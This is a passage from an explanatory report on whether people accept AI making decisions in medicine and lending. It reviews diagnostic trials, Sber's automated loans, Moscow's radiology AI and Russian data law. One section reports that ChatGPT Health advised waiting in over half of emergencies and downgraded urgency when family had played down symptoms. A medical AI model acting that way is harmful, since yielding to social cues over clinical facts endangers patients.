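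Worry about uniqueness can't be the whole explanation, because Bigman and Gray's participants objected to a machine making decisions even about a child they had never met. The worry probably matters more in people's own ordinary care than in dramatic choices about strangers. Sber asked about people in general, so its question may not have captured some of it.

This objection could fade too, if AI takes more of a person's circumstances into account and people believe that it does, though convincing them may take longer than improving the technology. In finance, people's reluctance to share their account transactions is another obstacle, because it leaves AI with little data for personalisation.

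### Responsibility and the wish to appeal

When a decision goes wrong, people want someone to answer for it, and a program can't be ashamed, lose a licence or go to prison. An experiment from the Higher School of Economics shows how Russians attribute responsibility when AI is involved, although its subject is war. In *Lay Attribution of Agency and Responsibility to AI and Remotely Piloted Drones*, Zernova and Rodionova (2025) gave 1,103 people online descriptions of operations involving two countries, varying the type of operation and whether the actor was a human, an AI drone or a remotely piloted drone.

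Participants attributed the most responsibility to humans, less to drones with AI, and the least to remotely piloted drones. They ranked the three in the same order on agency, the capacity to act on one's own. So they saw AI as more than a tool but held it less responsible than a person. If AI replaces a human decision-maker, either someone else takes on some of the responsibility the human would have carried, or nobody does.

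The remotely piloted drone probably came last because a human pilot controls it. Similarly, when an AI only advises, a doctor or loan officer makes the decision, so most of the responsibility should stay with a person.

The ranking could plausibly hold in a hospital or a bank, but the size of the differences may not. Soldiers act under orders and on behalf of a state, whereas a doctor has a personal duty to the patient, who can complain or sue. Zernova and Rodionova also found that participants attributed more agency to their own country's side, and that kind of loyalty hardly arises when someone reads a chest X-ray. The experiment also measured whom people hold responsible, not whom they want to decide. It supports the idea that AI leaves a gap in responsibility, but it doesn't show that people object because of that gap.

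The Chinese experiment on family doctors comes a bit closer to showing this. *More AI, Less Care-Seeking?* interprets the sharp drop at the point where AI took over as resistance based as much on who holds authority and is visibly accountable as on accuracy. But doubts about AI's competence could produce a similar drop.

Better AI would make errors rarer, but people harmed by the remaining errors would still want someone to hold responsible. Changes in the law could do more to meet that need. Half of the Greek respondents would hold the AI company responsible for harm, and a clear rule making it responsible might satisfy people who mainly want compensation. It would do less for those who want the person who made the mistake to face them and explain it.

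People may also object to AI because they want to be able to appeal, which is different from wanting a person to make the first decision. This explanation fits Sber's finding that respondents wanted access to a human specialist, and VTB's finding that people were reluctant to let a robot resolve a complaint.

There is less experimental evidence on appeals. Starke and Lünich discuss the chance to receive an explanation, file a complaint or go to court as part of a fair process, and their participants tended to reject AI as the sole decision-maker. But the experiment didn't vary the right to complain separately from the decision-maker. A cleaner test would have AI refuse the loan in every version and tell only half of the participants that a loan officer would review the case on request. If that half accepted the refusal as readily as one from a human, the wish to appeal would explain most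 of the objection.

Unlike doubts about accuracy, this wish doesn't depend on how good AI is on average. As AI improves, fewer people will have grounds to appeal, but someone wrongly refused a mortgage will need a review just as much. A bank could provide one without giving the first decision back to its staff, as long as the reviewer has the authority and time to reach a different decision.

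## Trials of AI advice followed by a human decision

A person who can overrule AI can correct its mistakes but can also replace its right answers with wrong ones. Whether the arrangement that 80% of Sber's respondents preferred leads to good decisions depends largely on which happens more often.

### When overrides help

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays to assess. AI alone would assess 900 correctly, and a doctor alone 800. The doctor has the final say and overrides the AI's recommendation in 100 cases. In 25 of these the doctor corrects an AI error, in 70 the doctor replaces a right answer with a wrong one, and in the other 5 both are wrong. The hospital ends up with 900 + 25 − 70 = 855 right decisions.

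Overrides therefore help only if they correct more errors than they introduce.

The doctor in this example is fairly good at spotting errors. The AI is wrong in 10% of all cases but in 30% of the cases the doctor overrides, three times the rate expected by chance. The overrides still lower accuracy, because there are nine times as many right answers to spoil as errors to correct. Improving on a better AI would be even harder. If the AI were right in 980 of the 1,000 cases, a doctor who made 100 overrides could correct at most 20 errors and would spoil at least 80 right answers.

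A doctor who has the final say after hearing the AI's advice makes 855 right decisions. That is 55 more than the doctor would make without AI, but 45 fewer than the AI would make alone.

The count also gives every error equal weight. If the 25 corrected errors were missed tumours and the 70 new ones were unnecessary follow-up scans, the overrides would be worth having as long as a missed tumour was more than 2.8 times as bad as an unnecessary scan (70 ÷ 25).

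### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias means accepting a machine's recommendation without enough checking, including when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

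Doctors who received unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those whose advice contained planted errors averaged 73.3%. The gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, doctors averaged about 28 points lower on those cases.

The trial shows roughly how much worse doctors do when they get a wrong recommendation. It doesn't show how much harm automation bias does overall, because only a poor model would be wrong half the time.

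Automation bias is easy to overestimate, because a doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the AI may have reached it independently. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, and in some of them an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, 55.8% of the doctors' first diagnoses matched it if they could see it, compared with 38.8% if it was hidden. Around two-thirds of the apparent copying would thus have happened anyway, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance.

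People can also reject good advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026), 97 doctors, mostly French kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult written cases. Those in the AI group gave their own diagnoses, saw suggestions from GPT-5 and could then revise their answers. In 178 responses, the doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right. The doctors corrected 85 of these and left 93 wrong. Only 1 of 69 initially right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion.

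For these specialists, too little trust was a far bigger problem than too much. The two trials aren't directly comparable, so the Pakistani doctors weren't necessarily more gullible. The French-led team used errors that GPT-5 made on its own, while the researchers in Pakistan inserted errors deliberately. The kidney specialists had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may have made them more reluctant to change their minds.

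### Results up to 2024

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the results are mostly evidence about AI as an adviser.

People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 on a scale much like Cohen's d, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The hospital's 855 right decisions follow the same pattern, falling between 800 for people alone and 900 for AI alone.

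That average combines two opposite results. People working with AI did better than either alone when people were better than AI (by 0.46 over people alone), but worse than AI alone when AI was better (by 0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an earlier study that used the same set-up for different tasks. AI was right about 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. People scored 55% on the reviews without AI and 69% with it. On the birds, they scored 81% without AI and 90% with it.

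By overriding the AI, people added a net four errors per hundred reviews but removed a net 17 per hundred birds. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, which fits these results well. If they are right, the accuracy argument for giving people the final say is weakening, because AI's progress keeps reducing the number of tasks at which people are better.

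These experiments are now old. ChatGPT came out only seven months before the period ended, and in most tasks participants chose from a fixed set of answers.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested a chatbot with 50 American doctors in late 2023. The doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the other half could use only the latter. Graders who didn't know who had written each answer scored the diagnoses, the reasoning and the proposed next steps.

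The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained almost nothing from an adviser that did much better than they did. Goh and colleagues had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, while the doctors wrote their own, which may explain part of the gap. Doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. As *Augmentation or erosion?* points out, the trial didn't test either explanation.

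GPT-4 was more useful for treatment decisions. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a second trial, in which 92 doctors worked on five cases about managing a patient's care. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case than those without it.

### Doctors with newer AI systems

Later trials found larger gains. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, gave 70 American doctors the same kind of cases as Goh and colleagues. This time the researchers had set up GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the doctor's, point out where they disagreed and comment on both. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering and averaged 85%. The other group answered first, averaging 75%, and rose to 82% after consulting the AI.

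On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the second group's score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, so the changes did more good than harm. In making these changes, though, doctors were dropping their own answers rather than overriding the AI.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports an even larger effect among 58 doctors in Pakistan. Those who could consult a chatbot averaged 71.4%, compared with 42.6% for those who couldn't. The table compares the trials that also tested AI alone. Its last column shows the share of the gap between unaided doctors and AI alone that doctors closed by using AI.

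| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone | Share of the AI's lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI second | 75% | 82% | 87% | 58% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI first | 75% | 85% | 87% | 83% |
| *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* | 42.6% | 71.4% | about 83% | 71% |
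| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% | 51% |

(Everett and colleagues' abstract gives 90% for AI alone, which would lower the shares to 47% and 67%.)

Doctors with AI didn't beat AI alone in any of these trials, although the gap in Everett and colleagues' trial was small enough to be chance. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a meta-analysis of 52 studies of health workers using AI, in which the combination sometimes beat both the workers alone and the AI alone, but less often than the researchers had expected.

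Not every recent trial found more accurate diagnoses. A chatbot that European regulators had cleared for medical diagnosis made doctors faster at rheumatology cases but no more accurate, according to MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026). In the Spanish simulation, one of the doctor's top three diagnoses was right in 74.6% of consultations with AI, compared with 62.3% without it. But the doctors without AI could not look anything up, and at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

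The scores for AI alone also come from favourable conditions, because someone had already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the relevant findings and written them up. That is much of the work of diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study of 80 outpatients in which the diagnosis that doctors reached from the referral letter and the patient's account matched the final one in 66 cases. An AI that scores 87% on a written case might do much worse if it had to decide alone about a patient in a waiting room. The written-case trials are therefore better evidence that doctors fail to use good advice than that a hospital could do without doctors.

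### Trials with real patients

The largest trial in ordinary clinics took place in Kenya. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, to work with or without an AI adviser built into the patient record. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics between April and July 2025.

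Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinical officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but this difference could be due to chance. The estimated effect ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more. Only about 20 in 1,000 patients had treatment fail, so there was little room for improvement.

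The clinical officers often didn't follow the advice. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 cases in which the AI had raised its most serious alert. The panel rated the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The clinical officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered the officers' response unjustified in 72% of cases. This is the same failure the kidney specialists showed, but with patients in the room, and it could help explain why mostly sound advice had so little measurable effect on patients' health.

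*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied health workers with less training than doctors at two clinics in Nigeria. For each of 660 visits, a health worker drew up a care plan, received comments from AI and revised the plan. A doctor then examined and treated the same patient, and later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which. This is an unusually good test because the doctor had met the patient and wasn't relying on the health worker's notes.

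After seeing the AI's comments, the health workers changed the prescription for 54% of patients. They reported that the AI helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, but the doctors found little improvement. The doctors found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the share was only about one point lower in the revised plans, a difference that could be chance. The share of plans with a missing medicine did fall, by 2.5 points.

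The AI made nearly four recommendations per patient, and those on tests and prescriptions were about as likely to move a health worker's plan away from the doctor's as towards it. The health workers followed a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at choosing the ones that would bring their plans closer to the doctor's. Their final say therefore did little to filter out bad advice here, though filtering is its main purpose.

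The doctors could also be wrong. For 59 visits, Abaluck and colleagues also asked more highly trained academic doctors to compare the plans on paper. The share of plans in which the academics found errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision, while the doctors who had treated the same 59 patients saw no clear improvement. The academics may have known more about long-term risks such as high blood pressure, or the treating doctors may have known better what their patients would do. Laboratory tests, a more independent check, gave mixed results. With AI, health workers ordered fewer needless malaria tests but more needless tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and they found no more of the patients who had these conditions.

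In the Kenyan study, experts rated the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans as clearly better, but they judged from the written records, so AI may have improved the records more than the care.

### Breast screening and dividing up the cases

The best evidence of benefit to real patients comes from breast screening, where two radiologists normally read each scan. In MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's public screening programme, AI first estimated the risk that a scan showed cancer. One radiologist then read each low- or intermediate-risk scan, and two read each high-risk scan, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. The radiologists could see the AI's findings.

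*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that radiologists using AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. False alarms didn't rise significantly. Between screenings, 12% fewer cancers came to light, though that difference could be due to chance. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports a similar rise in detection in a German study of 463,094 women, from 5.7 to 6.7 per 1,000.

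Radiologists with AI clearly did better than radiologists without it. These comparisons had no group in which AI decided alone, so it is unknown whether radiologists with AI did better than AI alone would have.

In the Swedish arrangement, a radiologist looked at every scan, but AI determined which scans a second radiologist would see, so its role wasn't purely advisory either. This is similar to what 13% of respondents in Sber's poll wanted, which was to give AI the simple tasks, except that a person still checked the easy cases.

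Dividing scans between AI and radiologists may work better than giving every radiologist AI advice on every scan. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a study of 227 radiologists in which AI read chest X-rays better than 78% of them, but showing them its output did not improve their readings on average. The radiologists gave the output too little weight. Seeing it helped when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, and did harm when the AI was unsure. Pranav Rajpurkar, whose team ran the study, proposes that AI read the scans it is confident about and that doctors read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure themselves.

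This would take away people's final say in exactly those cases where overriding the AI is likely to replace a right answer with a wrong one. It would also make any error the AI is confident about very hard to catch. There is little direct evidence on how well it works. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the task between people and AI in advance. On average, the combination beat both people alone and AI alone by 0.22, but with so few experiments that could be chance.

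### Members of the public using chatbots

Patients who consult a chatbot at home also have the final say, but they have no medical training to help them judge its advice. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read a description of a medical problem and imagined having it at home. They listed the conditions they suspected and chose what to do, on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a fourth used whatever they normally would, usually an internet search.

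The chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full description directly. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. People without a chatbot did better, with 1.76 times the odds. The chatbots alone were right about what to do 56.3% of the time, and people using them were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as people without one.

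The researchers read the conversations to find out why the chatbots' knowledge didn't reach the participants. A relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of conversations, so some of the failures occurred before the chatbot had given any useful advice. In 16 of the 30 conversations they examined closely, the participant's first message left out information the chatbot needed. The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

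The rest of the loss came afterwards, when people chose among the chatbots' suggestions. Of the conditions the chatbots suggested, 34% were right, compared with 38.7% of those the participants finally listed. Like the Nigerian health workers, the participants were hardly better than chance at picking out the good suggestions.

The gap between 94.9% and 34.5% somewhat overstates how much good advice people disregarded, because the chatbots tested alone had a complete description written by doctors, which patients at home don't have. Even people who always followed the chatbots' advice would have chosen the wrong course of action in more than four cases out of ten.

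All three chatbots are now well out of date. A newer chatbot might reduce the first kind of loss by prompting users for the missing information, but it isn't obvious that people would choose better among its suggestions.

In a 2026 evaluation cited in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, ChatGPT Health advised waiting 24 to 48 hours in more than half of the emergencies. In borderline cases it was far more likely to change its recommendation, mostly towards less urgent care, if the message mentioned that friends or family had played down the symptoms. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three newer models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 gave the most acceptable answers, but all three sometimes underestimated how urgent a case was. Neither evaluation measured what real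 people did with the answers.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) did involve real users. The researchers offered 5,960 American adults on the Google Health app either an ordinary chatbot or one of two versions of an AI agent designed to guide them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more thorough and better suited to the patient's situation, and people who used an agent were more likely to feel prepared. This suggests that guiding the conversation helps with the information people leave out. But feeling prepared doesn't mean people made better decisions, and because every group used AI, the study doesn't show whether people do better with AI than without it. None of these newer studies repeats Bean and colleagues' comparison.

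### Explanations, training and the order of work

A quarter of Sber's respondents said that explanations from AI would do most to increase their trust. Explanations may well do that, but they don't reliably improve decisions. In Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis, neither explanations nor showing people how confident the AI was significantly affected how well people and AI performed together. In interviews cited by *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, however, clinicians regarded being able to understand the AI's reasons, and to override it, as essential for safety. An explanation can help a doctor catch a mistake, but a wrong recommendation can also come with a persuasive explanation.

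It is unclear how much training helps doctors use AI advice. Trained doctors in Pakistan gained 29 points from using a chatbot, while the untrained American doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial gained two. But the Pakistani doctors who worked without the chatbot had taken the same course, so the trial doesn't isolate the course's effect. The Pakistani doctors also scored much lower without AI (42.6% against 74%), which left them far more room to improve. The doctors misled by planted errors had received 20 hours of training. A course might make doctors more willing to use good advice without making them much better at recognising bad advice.

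Patients in the German eye-clinic experiment trusted a suggested diagnosis more when the doctor had looked at the images before seeing the AI's assessment. The evidence on accuracy leans slightly against that order. In Everett and colleagues' trial, overall scores didn't differ significantly between the two orders, but doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. In the meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when the case passed from clinician to AI or from AI to clinician.

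Seeing the AI's advice first works well only if the AI is good. When the advice is wrong, a doctor who hasn't yet formed an opinion has less to compare it with.

The AI's advice can also be worse when the doctor answers first. In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors in the second group pasted their own answers into the chatbot along with the case. The chatbot was instructed to analyse the case independently before looking at those answers, but the researchers saw signs in the transcripts that the answers influenced its analysis. A second opinion is much less useful if it starts from the first, so a hospital that wants doctors to go first should probably keep their answers from the AI until it has produced its own.

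### Loan decisions

Paravisini and Schoar reported in 2013 on a randomised trial at a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses. Its credit committees decided on loan applications with or without a computer-generated credit score. Committees with the score worked more efficiently, referred fewer cases to managers and made more profitable loans. Committees also worked harder when they only expected to see a score later. The score was a simple statistical tool by today's standards. The trial supports computer advice over no advice, but because committees made all the decisions, it can't show whether the score would have done better alone.

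Counting right and wrong decisions is also less useful for loans than for diagnoses, because the two kinds of error cost the bank very different amounts. Suppose a default costs it 100,000 rubles and turning away a reliable customer costs it 10,000 in lost profit. A loan officer overrides the AI to refuse ten applicants, one of whom would have defaulted. The officer has corrected one error and introduced nine. This leaves the bank 10,000 rubles better off, though the nine reliable customers would surely have preferred that the officer follow the AI's advice.

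Banks also find it hard to tell whether such overrides help. If a loan officer approves an application that the AI would have refused, the bank eventually learns whether the customer repays, but if the officer refuses one that the AI would have approved, the bank can't learn whether the customer would have repaid. To check both kinds of override, the bank would have to lend to a random sample of the people its officers wanted to refuse.

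## Banks, clinics and the law in Russia

On 12 November 2026, the day before the survey opened, Herman Gref told investors that AI already makes 99% of the decisions in Sber's retail business. ПРАЙМ reported his remark two weeks before it reported that 80% of Russians don't want AI to make important decisions. Respondents may not have been thinking of consumer loans when they read "finance", but if they were, most of them rejected a practice that Sber, the survey's sponsor, had already adopted.

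Medicine has moved more slowly. In Moscow's clinics, AI marks up scans and a doctor signs the report. Russian law allows both arrangements, because its main restriction on automated decisions does not apply once the person has consented in writing.

### A consumer loan, step by step

Suppose a customer who earns 80,000 rubles a month opens a bank's app and asks to borrow 150,000 rubles over three years. The software first gathers what the customer typed in, the borrowing history that lenders share through credit bureaus and, for an existing customer, the income and spending visible in the account. Banks look closely at how much debt an applicant already has, according to deita.ru's *Каким россиянам банки сегодня одобряют кредиты* ("Which Russians banks approve for loans today", 2026). At 24% a year, the new loan would cost about 5,900 rubles a month. If the customer already pays 18,000 rubles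 a month on other debts, total repayments would take 30% of their income.

A model then estimates how likely the customer is to default, based on whether earlier borrowers with similar records defaulted. The credit score is that estimate, or a number of points derived from it.

The bank's rules turn the score into an answer. Suppose, as in the earlier loan example, that a default costs the bank 100,000 rubles and a repaid loan earns it 10,000. If *p* is the probability of default, lending is profitable on average when

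(1 − p) × 10,000 > p × 100,000

This holds when *p* is below 1/11, or about 9.1%. If the customer's risk is 6%, the bank can expect to gain 3,400 rubles, and the software approves the loan. At 12% it can expect to lose 3,200, and the software refuses.

Of every 100 applicants refused at a 12% risk of default, 88 would have repaid. By the bank's standard, none of those refusals was a mistake, because nobody could have known which 12 would default. A more accurate model could separate the two groups better, but the bank would still refuse some reliable customers.

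Employees choose the data, test the model and set the cut-off. They make the policy for all applicants, and AI applies it to each one. By the definition used here, each result is an automated decision, however much human work went into building the system.

Since September 2025 Russian law has made lenders wait four hours before paying out most approved consumer loans of 50,000 to 200,000 rubles, and 48 hours for larger ones, to give victims of fraud time to change their minds. The customer therefore keeps the final say over borrowing. A customer who is refused a loan may not learn why, because the consumer credit law lets a lender refuse without giving a reason unless another law requires one.

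### How many decisions Sber automates

Gref gave figures for AI lending on at least four occasions between March 2024 and November 2026. The table puts them in order.

| Source of the figures | Individuals | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | All decisions on consumer credit, mortgages and car loans | 40%, with a target of 60% by the end of the year |
| February 2026 | 99.9% of decisions | 75% on average, leaving out two products |
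| Moscow Startup Summit, 2026 | 100% of loans planned by the start of 2027 | 75% planned by the start of 2027 |
| Investor day, November 2026 | 99% of retail decisions | About 80% expected by the end of the year |

The first row comes from Cyprus Mail (2024), the second from Interfax's *All banking processes could be transferred to AI going forward* (2026), and the third from Агентство «Москва»'s *Сбер планирует выдавать кредиты физлицам только через ИИ с 2027 года* ("Sber plans to lend to individuals only through AI from 2027").

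The figures for individuals don't quite fit together. If AI already made all these decisions in 2024, it is odd to plan for 100% in 2027. Most likely, Gref was rounding and counting slightly different things. The 2027 plan covers loans *issued* without human involvement, so an employee may still have handled some loans after AI made the decision. Either way, a person decides at most about one retail case in a hundred.

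For companies, the percentages probably refer to the number of decisions, not the amount of money lent. If people handle the largest requests, AI could make 80% of the decisions and still control a much smaller share of the lending. Interfax's *Sberbank wants to boost share of lending based on AI decisions* reports an earlier speech in which Gref said loans issued without human intervention made up about 60% of the total. These were the "plain vanilla" loans, while project finance, where a large project's future income repays the loan, still needed people. His eventual goal was 100%.

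All these numbers come from the bank, but they are consistent with evidence from the regulator, the Bank of Russia. In its survey, systemically important banks (those whose failure would endanger the whole financial system) put AI's autonomy in scoring individuals and small businesses at close to 100% (Interfax, 2025). In such cases, people mostly only develop and validate the models and decide when to launch them. People must still take part in decisions on complex loan products and large requests.

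Interfax's English text adds that "decision reviews" are fully automated in these cases. This probably refers to the initial review of an application. If it means reconsidering a refusal, a customer who appeals could get a second answer from the same system.

In a survey reported by the Bank of Russia (2025), one in five Russian financial companies used AI, and another third planned to introduce it within three years. Among banks, 24% were using it actively and 19% were running pilots. But customers are much more likely to encounter automated lending than those shares suggest, because the few banks that have automated the most are the biggest.

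Sber's Alexander Vedyakhin said publicly at the St Petersburg forum in June 2026 that AI already approves the overwhelming majority of loans, Nezavisimaya Gazeta (2026) reported. He had earlier presented the 2025 poll in which three-quarters of respondents treated AI's answers as advice.

### The bank's argument

Gref told investors that Sber does not aim to raise the share of AI decisions at any cost. He said the bank automates decisions because AI makes them more rationally, more accurately and faster, and because the bank loses less. In February he said losses were 60% lower than in manual processes. Companies now wait an average of five to seven minutes for an answer.

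Speed benefits borrowers as well as the bank. Gref also calls AI "independent", which is partly right, because a model has no relatives to favour and can't be bribed. But it still depends on the bank, which picks the data and the cut-off, and applicants can't check either.

The 60% is harder to interpret. People now handle the complex cases, so if Gref was comparing current automated loans with current manual ones, some of the gap comes from the difficulty of the cases, not from who decided them. A bank can also reduce its losses by refusing more people. Say loan officers approve 800 applicants and 40 of them default, a rate of 5%. If AI approves only 500 of those 800 and 10 default, the rate falls by 60%, to 2%, but 270 people who would have repaid no longer get a loan.

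Nothing suggests that Sber achieved its figure by refusing more people, and a better model can reduce defaults without doing so. To tell which happened, one would need the approval rates before and after, or a trial that randomly assigned similar applications to staff or AI.

Sberbank has a lot of money at stake in AI. Interfax's *Sberbank expects to make 550 bln rubles from implementing AI solutions* (2025) reports Gref's forecast of AI's total effect in 2026, which includes better pricing, lower credit losses and lower costs. The 550 billion rubles equals about a third of Sber's record profit for 2025, although it combines revenue with savings and so isn't a measure of profit.

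AI also influences lending before anyone applies. At the same event Gref said that an AI assistant generates loan offers, and that 96% of corporate clients who borrow had received individual ones. Choosing which clients get a cheap offer, and which get none, is a decision about those clients, even though an offer looks like help because the client can decline it.

Gref expects to go further. "We are moving toward eliminating people from all processes," he said in February, and in November he told investors that he sees Sber becoming fully autonomous, though under management, by the end of 2029. But at the startup summit he said he wasn't very worried about his own job, because he doesn't see AI replacing the heads of companies in the next ten years.

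### Scans in Moscow's clinics

Moscow began a large trial of AI on medical images in its public clinics in 2020. The programs analyse X-rays, CT scans and mammograms and mark areas that look suspicious. A radiologist, who can see both the original image and the marked copy, writes and signs the report. The AI therefore has an advisory role, close to what most of Sber's respondents chose.

AI has a larger role in reading mammograms. Since 2023 the city's compulsory health insurance has paid for AI to do the first of the two usual readings, with a radiologist doing the second. A doctor still makes the decision about every woman, but there is no longer a second doctor who might catch the first one's mistake.

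The city's diagnostics centre has also studied letting AI sort preventive chest scans on its own and set aside those it classes as normal. If no doctor reviewed those scans afterwards, each all-clear would be an automated decision about a patient.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether that is safe. If 1,000 of 100,000 preventive X-rays showed disease, a program that called every scan normal would be right 99% of the time and miss all 1,000 patients. Sensitivity, the share of diseased scans that a program flags, is a better guide. If a program with 99% sensitivity cleared 60,000 of those scans, 10 would belong to ill people, or one in 6,000. At 95% sensitivity, 50 would, or one in 1,200. Radiologists miss disease too, so it is hard to judge either sensitivity figure without knowing theirs.

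Russian radiology rules make a radiologist responsible for the report, so routinely clearing scans without a doctor would need an exception. The government could grant one under a 2020 law on experimental legal regimes, which lets it suspend particular rules for a limited trial.

A program that interprets scans for diagnosis counts as a medical device in Russia, and its maker has to register it with Roszdravnadzor, the federal health regulator, before clinics can use it. In 2020 the Health Ministry put AI software in the highest of its four risk classes. Roszdravnadzor can also intervene after registration, and in November 2023 it suspended Botkin.AI, a program for analysing medical images, because it saw a threat to patients' health.

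Registration partly provides the "checked reliability" mentioned in Sber's question. It wouldn't fully satisfy the quarter of respondents who put published independent tests first, because a patient who knows a program is registered still doesn't know how often it misses a tumour.

Sber's own medical chatbot estimates how critical each case is. A doctor can use that estimate as advice when deciding whom to see first, but if the clinic's software orders the queue by it, AI is deciding who waits.

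### Withdrawing the doctor in stages

Only 2% of Sber's respondents would let AI decide once someone had checked its reliability. One way to check it would be to require a doctor's approval at first and loosen that requirement as evidence builds up. Suppose a regulator let an AI system prescribe acne treatment to new patients, choosing only from a short list of medicines applied to the skin. The stages might look like this.

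| Patients | What the physician does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before it takes effect | AI, subject to approval |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | AI |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | AI |

The order is sensible because each stage produces evidence for the next, but the numbers of cases are small. If physicians found no serious error in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. After 500 without one, it could be up to about 0.6%. (Both are the usual 95% limits, roughly 3 divided by the number of cases.) That is probably good enough for a skin cream, but 500 cases would be far too few for clearing chest X-rays, where the example above depended on one missed patient in 1,200 or 6,000.

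The early stages also test the physicians. The trials of AI advice showed that people who approve a machine's suggestions sometimes accept wrong ones, so 100 approvals are weaker evidence than 100 prescriptions that a second doctor judged without seeing the AI's choice.

Sber's question included none of this. Some of the 80% might accept such a scheme for acne, and some of the 2% might think 500 patients are too few for more serious conditions.

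### Article 16 and the consent it asks for

Article 16 of Russia's federal law on personal data, No. 152-FZ, bans decisions based solely on automated processing of someone's personal data if they have legal consequences for that person or otherwise affect their rights and legitimate interests. The rule was in place long before chatbots.

The two exceptions are when the person has consented in writing, and when a federal law provides for such decisions and includes measures to protect people's rights. In either case, the organisation must explain how it makes the decision, what the legal consequences could be and how people can defend their rights. It must also let them object, and must consider any objection within 30 days and tell them the result.

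A bank can therefore legally automate 99% of its retail decisions, presumably by relying on consent. The law treats electronically signed documents as equivalent to paper ones, so customers can consent from their phones. Since September 2025, organisations have had to ask for consent to data processing separately from other documents, which makes the request a little harder to hide in a loan application.

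A customer's consent is better evidence of what they want if they can decline and still have a loan officer consider the application. If declining ends the application, people who need the money will agree whatever they think of AI, so the number of consents is as poor a measure of their preferences as the number of people who accept a website's terms.

A bank might also argue that Article 16 doesn't apply to refusals. Nobody has a right to a loan, and a refusal creates no contract, so it arguably has no legal consequences. But the phrase about "legitimate interests" suggests that the article does apply, since a refusal can keep someone from getting a home. The article would more easily cover a scan that AI clears on its own, because a wrong all-clear plainly affects the patient's interests. To let AI clear scans alone, a clinic would need an exception from the radiology rules, as well as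 either the patient's written consent or a specific law allowing it.

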